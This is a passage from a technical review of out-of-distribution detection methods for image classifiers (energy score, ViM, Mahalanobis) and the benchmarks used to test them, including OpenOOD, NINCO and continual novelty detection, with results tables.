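| Mahalanobis, features before the head | 37.1% | 93.3% | 54.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy score | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.5% | 98.3% | 58.1% | 85.2% |
| Energy score after fine-tuning | 3.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 88.5% |

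On CIFAR-10, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score cut FPR95 by 18 points but raised AUROC by only one. On the texture images, the energy score improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but lowered AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%, so it did better at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images but worse across all thresholds.

On CIFAR-100, about three quarters of the FPR95 improvement came from one OOD dataset, the cropped LSUN images, where the rate fell from 66.5% to 35.3%. On the other five, the rate fell by about two points on average, and on house numbers the energy score was slightly worse. The gain was more even for a third network, trained on house numbers, whose average FPR95 fell from 22.5% to 13.8%.

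The Mahalanobis score had a higher average AUROC than the energy score on both CIFAR datasets, but the two failed on different images. With the CIFAR-100 network, the Mahalanobis score accepted 91.2% of the cropped LSUN images and 21.2% of the resized ones, while the energy score accepted 35.3% of the cropped images and 79.5% of the resized ones.

### Fine-tuning with two margins

Liu and colleagues also used energy as a training objective. They took a trained classifier and continued training it for ten epochs on the ID data together with unlabelled outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web. They first removed all CIFAR images from the collection. The loss adds two penalties to the usual classification loss. In the sign convention used here, and with the settings for CIFAR-10, it is

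loss = classification loss + 0.1 · (A + B)

- A is the average over ID images of max(0, 23 − S(x))².
- B is the average over outliers of max(0, S(x) − 5)².

An ID image avoids a penalty if it scores at least 23, and an outlier avoids one if it scores at most 5. An ID image with a score of 20 contributes (23 − 20)² = 9 to the ID average, and an outlier with a score of 7 contributes (7 − 5)² = 4 to the outlier average. For CIFAR-100, the ID margin was 27 and the outlier margin was again 5. Liu and colleagues chose the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on a validation set.

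They had also tried a single margin, which only requires ID images to score a certain amount above outliers. This stabilised the gap between the two groups but not the scores themselves, and training was less stable.

Fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3% on CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give uniform softmax probabilities on the same outliers, reached 8.5%. Fine-tuning changed the classification test error little, from 5.2% to just under 5% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues ran the fine-tuning with one random seed.

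Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what this objective rewards. If the network minimised the loss perfectly, its score with the CIFAR-10 margins would be

S(x) = 5 + 18 · p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that x comes from the ID data and not from the training outliers. The fine-tuned score would then rank inputs exactly as a two-class classifier trained on ID images and outliers would. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several such methods in the same way, the methods performed similarly.

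The score should therefore work best on novel inputs that resemble the outliers. The fine-tuned CIFAR-100 network still accepted 64.8% of the resized LSUN images, three times as many as the Mahalanobis score, which used no outliers. The resizing noise described in the Mahalanobis section may explain part of that difference.

### What the logits leave out

Wang and colleagues observe that feature-based and logit-based scores fail on different images. One reason is that the last layer discards information. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. An input can move any distance along such a direction without changing its energy score. In the driving model, the second feature is one such direction, so (4,0) and (4,10) have the same energy score.

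Feature-based scores can use these directions, but some of them ignore the classes. Wang and colleagues combine the two sources. They measure how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the region that training features usually occupy, and use the result as the logit of an additional, "virtual" class. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced the NINCO dataset, gives the intuition that meaningful features should lie in a low-dimensional space, and that the features of OOD inputs should also extend outside it.

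### Computing the ViM score

Let N be the number of features, W the weights of the last layer and b its biases, so that the logits are Wᵀf(x) + b. The method has five steps.

1. Shift the features. Compute the point o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, and subtract o from every feature vector. With the new origin, the logits are weighted sums without biases. The shifted vector is f′(x) = f(x) − o.
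2. Find the principal subspace. Put the shifted features of many training images into a matrix X, one image per row, and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, which contains most of the length of the training features. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others.
3. Measure the residual. Put the remaining N − D eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix R. The residual r(x) is the length of RRᵀf′(x), the part of the feature vector outside the principal subspace.
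4. Set the scaling constant. Add up the largest logits of the training images and divide by the sum of their residuals. The result is α.
5. Compute the virtual logit z₀ = α · r(x), add it to the C real logits and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the ViM score of Wang and colleagues, and a higher value means more likely OOD.

The scaling constant α makes the virtual logit as large, on average over the training images, as the largest real logit. Without it, a network with small residuals and large logits would give the virtual class almost no probability for any input. When α was multiplied by various factors, the original value worked best overall, and a wide range of values for D gave similar results. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, steps 2 to 4 need no class labels.

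The exponentials of the real logits add up to exp(S(x)) at T = 1, so the probability of the virtual class is

exp(z₀) / (exp(S(x)) + exp(z₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(x) − α · r(x)))

This probability falls whenever S(x) − α · r(x) rises. Ranking inputs from most to least likely ID by the ViM score is therefore the same as ranking them by

V(x) = S(x) − α · r(x)

which is the energy score minus the scaled residual. The two forms have the same AUROC and FPR95.

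If the principal subspace in the driving model is the first feature, then D = 1 and the residual is the absolute value of the second feature. With variances of 1, the average largest logit on the training images is about 16 and the average residual about 0.8, which gives α = 16/0.8 = 20. A car at (4, 0.8) gets V = 16 − 20 × 0.8 = 0. The input at (4,10), which has the same energy score as a typical car, gets 16 − 200 = −184. ViM corrects the energy score only for inputs outside the principal subspace, so the input at (10,0), which has no residual, gets 40, well above any ordinary car, although its Mahalanobis score of −36 marks it as unusual.

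### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They computed the subspace from 200,000 randomly chosen training images. The OOD data came from four datasets: a set of texture images; iNaturalist, photographs of plant and animal species; ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool detectors; and their own OpenImage-O. The table gives AUROC for BiT, a large convolutional network. KL Matching compares an input's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities of each class. "Residual alone" uses r(x) without the logits.

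| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.2% | 79.8% | 87.9% | 57.1% | 77.3% |
| Energy score | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% | 78.5% |
| KL Matching | 89.0% | 86.9% | 93.0% | 65.7% | 83.6% |
| Residual alone | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 90.9% |

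ViM had a higher AUROC than both of its components on every dataset. Its average FPR95 was 41.5%, compared with 53.3% for the Mahalanobis score and 79.7% for the energy score. On iNaturalist it came third, behind KL Matching and ReAct, which clips unusually large features before computing the energy score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual contains too little information for iNaturalist images. The average residual was 4.65 for those images and 8.16 for textures, where ViM did best.

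The lead was much smaller on a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with many more classes. ViM averaged an AUROC of 96.2%, the Mahalanobis score 96.0% and the energy score 94.9%. ViM also had the highest average AUROC on four other networks, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. On one of them, DeiT, ViM had an average FPR95 of 70.0%, worse than the 66.4% for the maximum softmax probability.

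ViM was also fast. Once the features were available, ViM scored the OpenImage-O images in 1.5 seconds, while Wang and colleagues' implementation of the Mahalanobis score took 2,135 seconds.

### OpenImage-O

Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O because existing OOD datasets for ImageNet were unreliable. Their creators had usually picked whole categories by name without checking each image. The texture dataset's "bubbly" category overlaps with the ImageNet class "bubble", and subsets of two datasets of scene photographs contained many images indistinguishable from ID images.

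OpenImage-O has 17,632 images, selected from the 125,436 test images of OpenImage-V3, a collection of Flickr photographs gathered without a fixed list of categories. For each image, an ImageNet classifier proposed the ten most likely classes, and human labellers saw the most similar ImageNet pictures from each. They marked the image as OOD if it belonged to none of the ten classes. At least two people labelled each image independently, and the dataset keeps only images that they agreed were OOD. It could still include images from ImageNet classes that the classifier had not proposed.

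A dataset with one central theme can make a detector that happens to suit it look better than it is. To estimate this risk, Wang and colleagues compared the best AUROC on each dataset with the average over nine detectors, using BiT. The gap was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O.

The OOD labels hold only for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. If a network later learned a class that appears in OpenImage-O, the images of that class would become ID, and someone would have to find and remove them.

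### What each method needs when a new task arrives

| Method | Needed to score an input | Needed beforehand | Changed by a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Logits | Nothing except a threshold | Number and size of the logits |
| Fine-tuned energy score | Logits | ID images, outliers and two margins | The logits, and possibly which outliers are still OOD |
| ViM | Logits, features, o, R and α | Features and logits of many training images | The logits, the features, o, the subspace and α |

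Adding a class adds a logit to the energy score's sum, so the score adapts automatically in that respect, but its scale also changes. With C classes, an input whose logits are all zero has an energy score of log C, which is 0.7 for two classes, 2.3 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. The constant Z also changes whenever the weights change, so scores from before and after an update are not comparable even under the density interpretation. The threshold therefore needs resetting after each task. Resetting it is not enough if the scores of old classes fall relative to those of OOD inputs, as ElAraby and colleagues observed when the average for a first task dropped from about 18 to 6.

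Fine-tuning also causes a problem when the outliers include a class the model must learn later. If they contain e-scooter riders, the driving model learns to give them low scores, and later training has to undo this. Liu and colleagues could remove all CIFAR images from their outliers because they knew every ID class in advance, but a continual learner does not know its future classes. Repeating the fine-tuning after each task also requires ID images of the old classes. Methods that adapt energy regularisation to continual learning have to take these from a replay buffer or do without them.

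ViM has to replace every stored quantity after an update. The point o depends on the last layer, which grows with each new class. The subspace depends on the features, and α depends on the features and the logits. In the Mahalanobis section's example, training on e-scooters moved the car features from around (4,0) to around (2,2). Even if the head adapted so that a typical car's energy score stayed at 16, the old subspace would give the car a residual of 2 and a score of 16 − 20 × 2 = −24, compared with about 0 before the update.

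With a frozen network, the detector could do most of the update without the old images. It could store the matrix XᵀX, add the new task's matrix to it and recompute the eigenvectors. Correcting for the new o would require only the sum and number of the old feature vectors. Recomputing the constant α would still require the old images' largest logits and residuals, both of which depend on the enlarged set of classes.

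When the features change, ViM needs old images to recompute its subspace. Gupta and colleagues accordingly place ViM among detectors that need calibration after every task, and the energy score among those that work directly on the model's outputs. Their benchmark calibrates with data from the current task. A subspace computed from that data alone would describe the newest classes, so images of older classes could have large residuals.

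A replay buffer holds images of all classes, but typically only 2,000 in total, whereas Wang and colleagues used 200,000. For a network with 2,048 features, 2,000 images cannot span the feature space, and a subspace computed from them would probably fit the stored images better than new images of the same classes. The stored images would then have unusually small residuals, which would make α too large and the scores of new ID images too low.

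## OpenOOD and the fixed-split benchmark

The papers that introduced the Mahalanobis score, the energy score and ViM used different networks, OOD datasets and tuning rules, so their results do not show which score works best. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the test set-ups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. OpenOOD, which Yang and colleagues released in 2022, runs detectors on the same networks and images. Version 1.5 covers about 40 methods.

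### Two ways to make a split

Splitting one dataset by class is the standard test in open-set recognition. Researchers usually train on six classes of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN or CIFAR-10 and hold out the other four, or train on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and hold out 180. The difficulty depends on which classes are held out, so they average over five splits. All the images come from the same source, so a detector cannot rely on differences in resolution or framing. However, the test uses a small classifier that nobody would use in practice, and Zhang and colleagues object that this makes it less representative of real conditions.

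Anyone can test a standard classifier with OOD images from a different dataset, for example SVHN images for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. But SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in much more than class, and a detector may respond to any of those differences.

Yang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 88.8% with all of CIFAR-10 as ID and clearly different datasets as OOD, but 42.9%, worse than chance, on the six/four split of CIFAR-10. The energy score had 88.9% and 84.9% on the same two tests. Most methods were more consistent than the Mahalanobis score. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found a strong correlation between performance on the two kinds of test. They also found that Outlier Exposure, the best method on the standard benchmarks, performed poorly on a larger one.

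### What OpenOOD tests

Version 1.5 has four standard benchmarks, each with its own ID dataset.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
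| ImageNet-200 (200 ImageNet classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out OpenImage-O images |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet classes that are outside ImageNet-1K but close to it in meaning. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by content. CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, also show objects, while its far-OOD sets show digits, textures or scenes. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed. In the ImageNet benchmarks, "near" means "hard for current detectors". Version 1 listed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD for ImageNet, but version 1.5 lists them as far-OOD.

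Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images that *CSI* had found to contain artificial noise.

Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier papers often tuned them on the test data. OpenOOD v1.5 picks the settings with the highest AUROC on a separate validation set of ID and OOD images. It also gives methods that train on outliers a set of outlier classes that do not appear in the test data. In version 1, the training outliers overlapped with the test outliers, which Zhang and colleagues say silently turned OOD detection into supervised classification.

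The benchmark reports AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve). If OOD is the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. Version 1 treats ID as the positive class and version 1.5 treats OOD as positive, so their AUPR figures measure different things.

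All these tests use ordinary ID images. In the "full-spectrum" test, Zhang and colleagues add ID images that look unusual: ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. A detector should accept all of them, because they still show ID classes. On ImageNet-1K, adding them lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most methods by more than ten points, and that of the maximum softmax probability from 76.0% to 60.8%. For the driving model, this kind of error would mean flagging cars as novel because of bad weather.

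Zhang and colleagues plan a version 2 that extends the benchmark to object detection, segmentation and text. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) still used the version 1.5 datasets to test a new score in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, although they tuned the score on images of random noise instead of OpenOOD's validation images. Other researchers have built separate benchmarks for newer kinds of model. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), for example, combines web-search and generated images to test vision-language models, which relate pictures to text.

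### How the three scores rank

The table gives AUROC percentages from version 1.5 as "near-OOD / far-OOD". Results for the first three datasets are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, and those for ImageNet-1K come from a public ResNet-50.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
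| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |

ViM was the best of the four on far-OOD images with every dataset. It fell behind both logit-based scores on near-OOD images, except with CIFAR-10, probably because images resembling the ID classes have small residuals, so the residual adds little information. The energy score beat the maximum softmax probability on far-OOD images but trailed it by less than a point on three of the four near-OOD tests.

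The Mahalanobis score came last in all eight comparisons. The version that combines several layers did even worse, with 73.9% on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, although the 2018 paper had reported at least 97.2% in every test. OpenOOD uses more varied OOD datasets and does not allow tuning on them.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. Lee and Kang averaged each detector's results over 11 ImageNet classifiers, using the OOD datasets of version 1.5. Mahalanobis++, which normalises the features, averaged 87.3%. ViM averaged 85.5% with its subspace size chosen to suit the test sets, the maximum softmax probability 82.0% and the energy score 75.8%. Across the individual networks, the energy score ranged from 52.5% to 90.4%. A score chosen from the ResNet-50 column above could therefore perform poorly on a different network.

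### OOD sets that contain ID classes

If a benchmark labels a picture of an ID class as OOD, a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein measured how often images are mislabelled this way. They took 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes.

| OOD dataset | Images showing an ID class |
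|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from a class that overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Others happen to show an ID object, such as a zebra in the "striped" texture category.

A detector set to accept 95% of ID images would accept about 0.95 × 57% ≈ 54% of the Species images even if it rejected every truly OOD one. The mislabelled images also lower the scores of better networks more. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

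After the researchers removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. Contamination had therefore also made the difference between the two scores look smaller. OpenOOD v1.5 includes SSB-hard and Textures, and SSB-hard makes up half of the benchmark's near-OOD average for ImageNet. If the SSB-hard sample is representative, about 20,000 of the 49,000 SSB-hard images show an ID class.

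For their replacement, NINCO, they chose 64 OOD classes, checked every image themselves alongside a classifier's top five predictions, and dropped any image that showed an ID object or was ambiguous, which left 5,879 images. Results for each class show where a detector fails. The best combination on average, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal images as ID, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of doughnut images, which it confused with bagels.

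They also built 17 tests from artificial images, such as plain black or white ones. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM and the Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt network, both accepted every black, white and grey image. A broken camera could easily produce such images, but an average over natural photographs would not reveal these failures.

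Hand-checked sets have grown since then. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

Errors occur on the ID side too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 images in ImageNet's validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators confirmed 655 as OOD, found that 962 showed an ImageNet class, and could not decide on the other 980. One of the OOD images shows a Denison barb, a fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". The 655 images are a very hard test because human checkers had once accepted them as ImageNet classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the images at the threshold that accepts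 95% of ID images (FPR95). No method they tried, including those for vision-language models, had an FPR95 below 51%.

### Class differences and dataset differences

A detector can succeed for the wrong reason even if every label is correct. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a common test that trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplane, car, ship and truck, and takes its OOD images from CIFAR-100 classes such as bee, porcupine and baby. It is unclear whether a detector that does well on this test is responding to a new kind of object or only to low-level differences between the images.

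Their Semantic Shift Benchmark tries to vary only the class. For ImageNet, they used the tree of meanings that organises its categories, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal". They ranked candidate OOD classes by their total path length to all 1,000 ID classes, then selected 1,000 distant classes as an "easy" set and 1,000 close ones as a "hard" set, which is the source of SSB-hard. With a ResNet-50, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. Increasing the number of randomly chosen OOD classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6%, so the choice of classes mattered much more than their number.

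The benchmark also includes datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. The bird pictures are labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape. Vaze and colleagues trained on 100 species and grouped the other 100 by how many attributes they share with the known ones. The maximum logit reached 88.3% on the easiest species and 79.3% on the rest. These tests come closest to the driving model's problem, because e-scooter riders and pedestrians also appear in the same street and in front of the same camera.

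Choosing OOD classes for their similarity to ID classes makes mislabelled images more likely. For example, the SSB classes include "rainbow lorikeet", while ImageNet-1K already has "lorikeet". Isolating new classes well requires inspecting the images by hand, as was done for NINCO.

### Rankings that change

The best detector can depend on the choice of dataset pair. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested three detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, without tuning on OOD images. The Mahalanobis score beat the maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, but lost the others. When they repeated the experiment with 10% of the training data, it beat the maximum softmax probability on only seven pairs and ODIN on only three. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes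 many images to estimate well.

Two constructed examples show why no type of score can be best in every case. In one, the OOD points lie far from all the ID points and from the boundary between the two classes. The softmax probability is highest there, so it gets an AUROC of 0%, while a score based on the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, and a few unusual ID points lie near them. The softmax probability now gets 100% and the distance-based score 32.5%. Both scores classified all the ID test points correctly in both examples, so accuracy does not indicate which will detect novel inputs.

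The Mahalanobis score usually won in their tests, which also conflicts with the results of OpenOOD v1.5, where it came last. Both tests use ResNets and forbid tuning on the test data, but they differ in the OOD datasets, the training recipe and the details of the method. These differences are enough to change the ranking this much.

Training the classifier better can improve detection more than changing the scoring method. On the Tiny ImageNet split, earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the maximum softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues raised it to 82.7% by training the classifier for longer, with stronger image augmentation and other standard techniques. The best specialised method in their comparison reached 79.3%. Across the standard open-set tests, the correlation between classification accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. It was weaker on ImageNet, at 0.88 for the hard classes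 and 0.63 for the easy ones.

### Fitting a detector to an OOD dataset

The Mahalanobis section described detectors that were fitted on OOD images and failed on images from a new source. Those results come from a larger experiment by Lee and Kang. The usual safeguard is to fit on some images of an OOD dataset and test on others. This keeps a detector from passing by memorising images, but it can still pass by learning what that dataset looks like. A detector fitted on house numbers could learn to recognise house numbers, pass a test on new ones, and still miss an e-scooter rider.

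The experiment split the ID images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset into two halves. In the usual test, the fit uses A and one half of an OOD dataset, and the evaluation uses B and the other half. In the hold-out test, the evaluation images are the same, but the OOD images for fitting come from all the other datasets. The drop in AUROC between the two tests measures how much of the result depended on fitting on images from the evaluation dataset. The experiment covered 11 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six OOD datasets.

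| What the researchers fitted on OOD images | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, not seen | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, chosen on the designated validation dataset | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, chosen on the test's own OOD dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
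| Linear fit on all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| Neural network on all features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on the features scored 98.91% on an OOD dataset it had seen and 91.65% on one it had not. Its gain over the score with nothing fitted fell from 9.8 points to about 2.5. The drop is larger at a fixed threshold, where the linear fit accepted as in-distribution 5.0% of OOD images from a dataset it had seen and 35.3% from one it had not. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 26.2% and 79.8%.

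The loss on unseen datasets depended mainly on whether the fit could tell which ID class an image resembled. The number of fitted parameters mattered less. When Lee and Kang kept the same 13 measurements and replaced the linear fit with networks of up to 540,000 parameters, the loss grew only from 1.9 to 3.6 points. To test the effect of class information, they gave a linear fit the distances from an image to every class mean, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size, which keeps the same numbers but hides which class each belongs to. The loss was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with the distances in class order, and 3.1 and 6.8 with them sorted. The fit with distances in class order lost more on all 17 networks.

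A detector fitted with class information can learn, for example, that images from one OOD dataset tend to lie near the class "sea lion". This helps it identify that dataset but helps little with others, whose images lie near different classes.

Lee and Kang also derive the size of the loss for a linear fit. Let Δ be the shift from the average features of the ID images to those of the OOD dataset in the test, in units that account for the covariance, and let |Δ| be its length. A fit that has seen this dataset points along Δ and separates the two groups by |Δ| standard deviations. A fit on other datasets points along their average shift, at an angle θ to Δ, and achieves a separation of only |Δ| cos θ. The loss is

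|Δ| · (1 − cos θ)

If the shift is 3 standard deviations, the average cos θ of 0.42 for fits with access to the classes reduces the separation from 3 to 1.26 and the AUROC from about 98% to 81%. For fits without access to the classes, the average was 0.91, which would lower the AUROC only to about 97%. The formula assumes that ID and OOD features have the same covariance. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses on ImageNet.

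Fitting on more OOD datasets reduces the problem. For the visible class distances on ImageNet, the loss fell from 13.7 points with one fitting dataset to 8.3 with four, and was still falling. But the fitting datasets never cover every source of novel inputs.

The constant in the second row sets the weight of the variance of the class distances relative to the nearest distance, as in *MahaVar*. Choosing it on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset caused no loss, but gained almost nothing over fitting nothing. Lee and Kang point out that this evidence is weakened because the designated datasets, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are also among the test datasets.

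### The case for fixed splits

Researchers can repair most of these faults without giving up the fixed split. They can check the images by hand, choose OOD classes from the same source as the ID classes, report each dataset separately and hold out whole datasets when fitting.

Fixed splits also require little compute. Once a network has processed the images, researchers can save the features and test any number of scores on them. Lee and Kang ran all their experiments on a single graphics card, and training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took them eight minutes. Comparing 40 methods on several datasets is therefore practical, whereas continual learning experiments require retraining the network for every task and every learning method.

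OpenOOD's results are repeatable. Lee and Kang reimplemented the scores and compared their results with OpenOOD's published near-OOD results for ResNet-50. The AUROC was 75.88% against 75.89% for the energy score and 72.07% against 72.08% for ViM. The far-OOD figures for these two scores differed by up to 0.7 points, probably because the datasets differed slightly.

A fixed split also isolates the effect of the detection score. If two detectors use the same network and the same images, any difference in AUROC comes from the detectors. In a continual learning experiment, a low AUROC could result from the score, forgetting, outdated statistics or a harder set of classes. Researchers can use a fixed-split result for a jointly trained network as a reference for telling these causes apart.

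### Six things a fixed split holds still

The same control means that a fixed split cannot measure what happens when any of the following changes:

1. The known classes stay the same. OpenOOD's two ImageNet benchmarks use the same OOD datasets, and the near-OOD AUROC of the energy score was 82.5% with 200 ID classes and 75.9% with 1,000. The comparison also involves two different networks, each trained on all its classes at once, so it does not measure the effect of adding classes to one network.
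2. The network stays the same. The stored statistics of the Mahalanobis score and ViM therefore never go out of date.
3. All the ID training data remain available. Pasarkar and Dieng found that their score kept its performance with statistics from only 1% of the training images, but the network itself had trained on all of them. A continual learner may have only a replay buffer, or no old images at all.
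4. The threshold always fits the current scores. FPR95 in effect sets a new, ideal threshold for each network, whereas a detector in use keeps its old one until someone resets it.
5. An OOD class remains OOD. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, a picture of a porcupine from CIFAR-100 is novel however often the detector sees it, because there is no step at which the network learns the class.
6. The measurement happens once. OpenOOD repeats its smaller benchmarks with three training runs, but every run tests a finished network at the same stage. The resulting AUROC cannot show whether detection for the first classes gets worse as the network learns later ones.

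## Continual Novelty Detection (2021): detectors tested on a sequence of tasks

Aljundi and colleagues varied most of what a fixed split keeps constant. They trained networks on one group of classes after another and ran four novelty detectors after each step. They describe the study, presented in 2022 at the first Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, as the first to test novelty detection under continual learning. Its networks (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) are convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the test design and the patterns it revealed remain more relevant.

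### Three sets of test images

After each training stage, Aljundi and colleagues sort test images into three sets:

- **In** contains images from any stage so far that the current network classifies correctly.
- **Out** contains images of classes that the network will learn in later stages.
- **Forg** (for "forgotten") contains images from earlier stages that the network classified correctly when it had just learned their classes, but now classifies wrongly.

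Suppose the driving model has just trained on e-scooters and will learn bicycles next. A car picture that it still labels "car" belongs to In, and a bicycle picture belongs to Out. A pedestrian picture that it used to label correctly but now labels "e-scooter rider" belongs to Forg. The pedestrian picture is still ID because the model has trained on pedestrians, so In is narrower than ID.

Some in-distribution images belong to none of the three sets and are left out of the test. For example, an image of a pedestrian that the model classified as a car from the start does not count as forgotten.

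Ideally, a detector would give the highest scores to In, lower ones to Forg and the lowest to Out. People could then tell forgotten images from novel ones, and use the forgotten images to refresh an old class instead of labelling them as something new.

### Two sequences of tasks

The first sequence splits the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet at random into ten stages of 20 classes, with 500 training images per class. Novel images therefore come from the same dataset as images of the learned classes.

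The second sequence has eight stages, each with its own dataset: flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers (SVHN).

The networks have either a separate output layer for each task, as in task-incremental learning, or one shared layer, as in class-incremental learning. Aljundi and colleagues call the shared layer the more realistic setting, but they tested it only on Tiny ImageNet.

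"Continual Novelty Detection" compares three learners that store no old images, using a separate output layer for each task. These are plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which uses distillation, and Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which regularises the parameters. It also tests two learners that use a shared output layer and replay 25 or 50 stored images per class. Experience Replay (ER) is the basic method. Separated Softmax for Incremental Learning (SSIL) computes the softmax and the distillation loss separately for each task, so that new classes interfere less with old ones.

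The table gives the results on Tiny ImageNet at the end of the sequence, for a ResNet.

| Output layer | Learner | Average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| Separate | MAS | 61.6% | 2.0% |
| Separate | LwF | 69.4% | 3.5% |
| Shared | ER, 25 images per class | 26.2% | 24.7% |
| Shared | ER, 50 images per class | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Shared | SSIL, 25 images per class | 31.3% | 15.6% |
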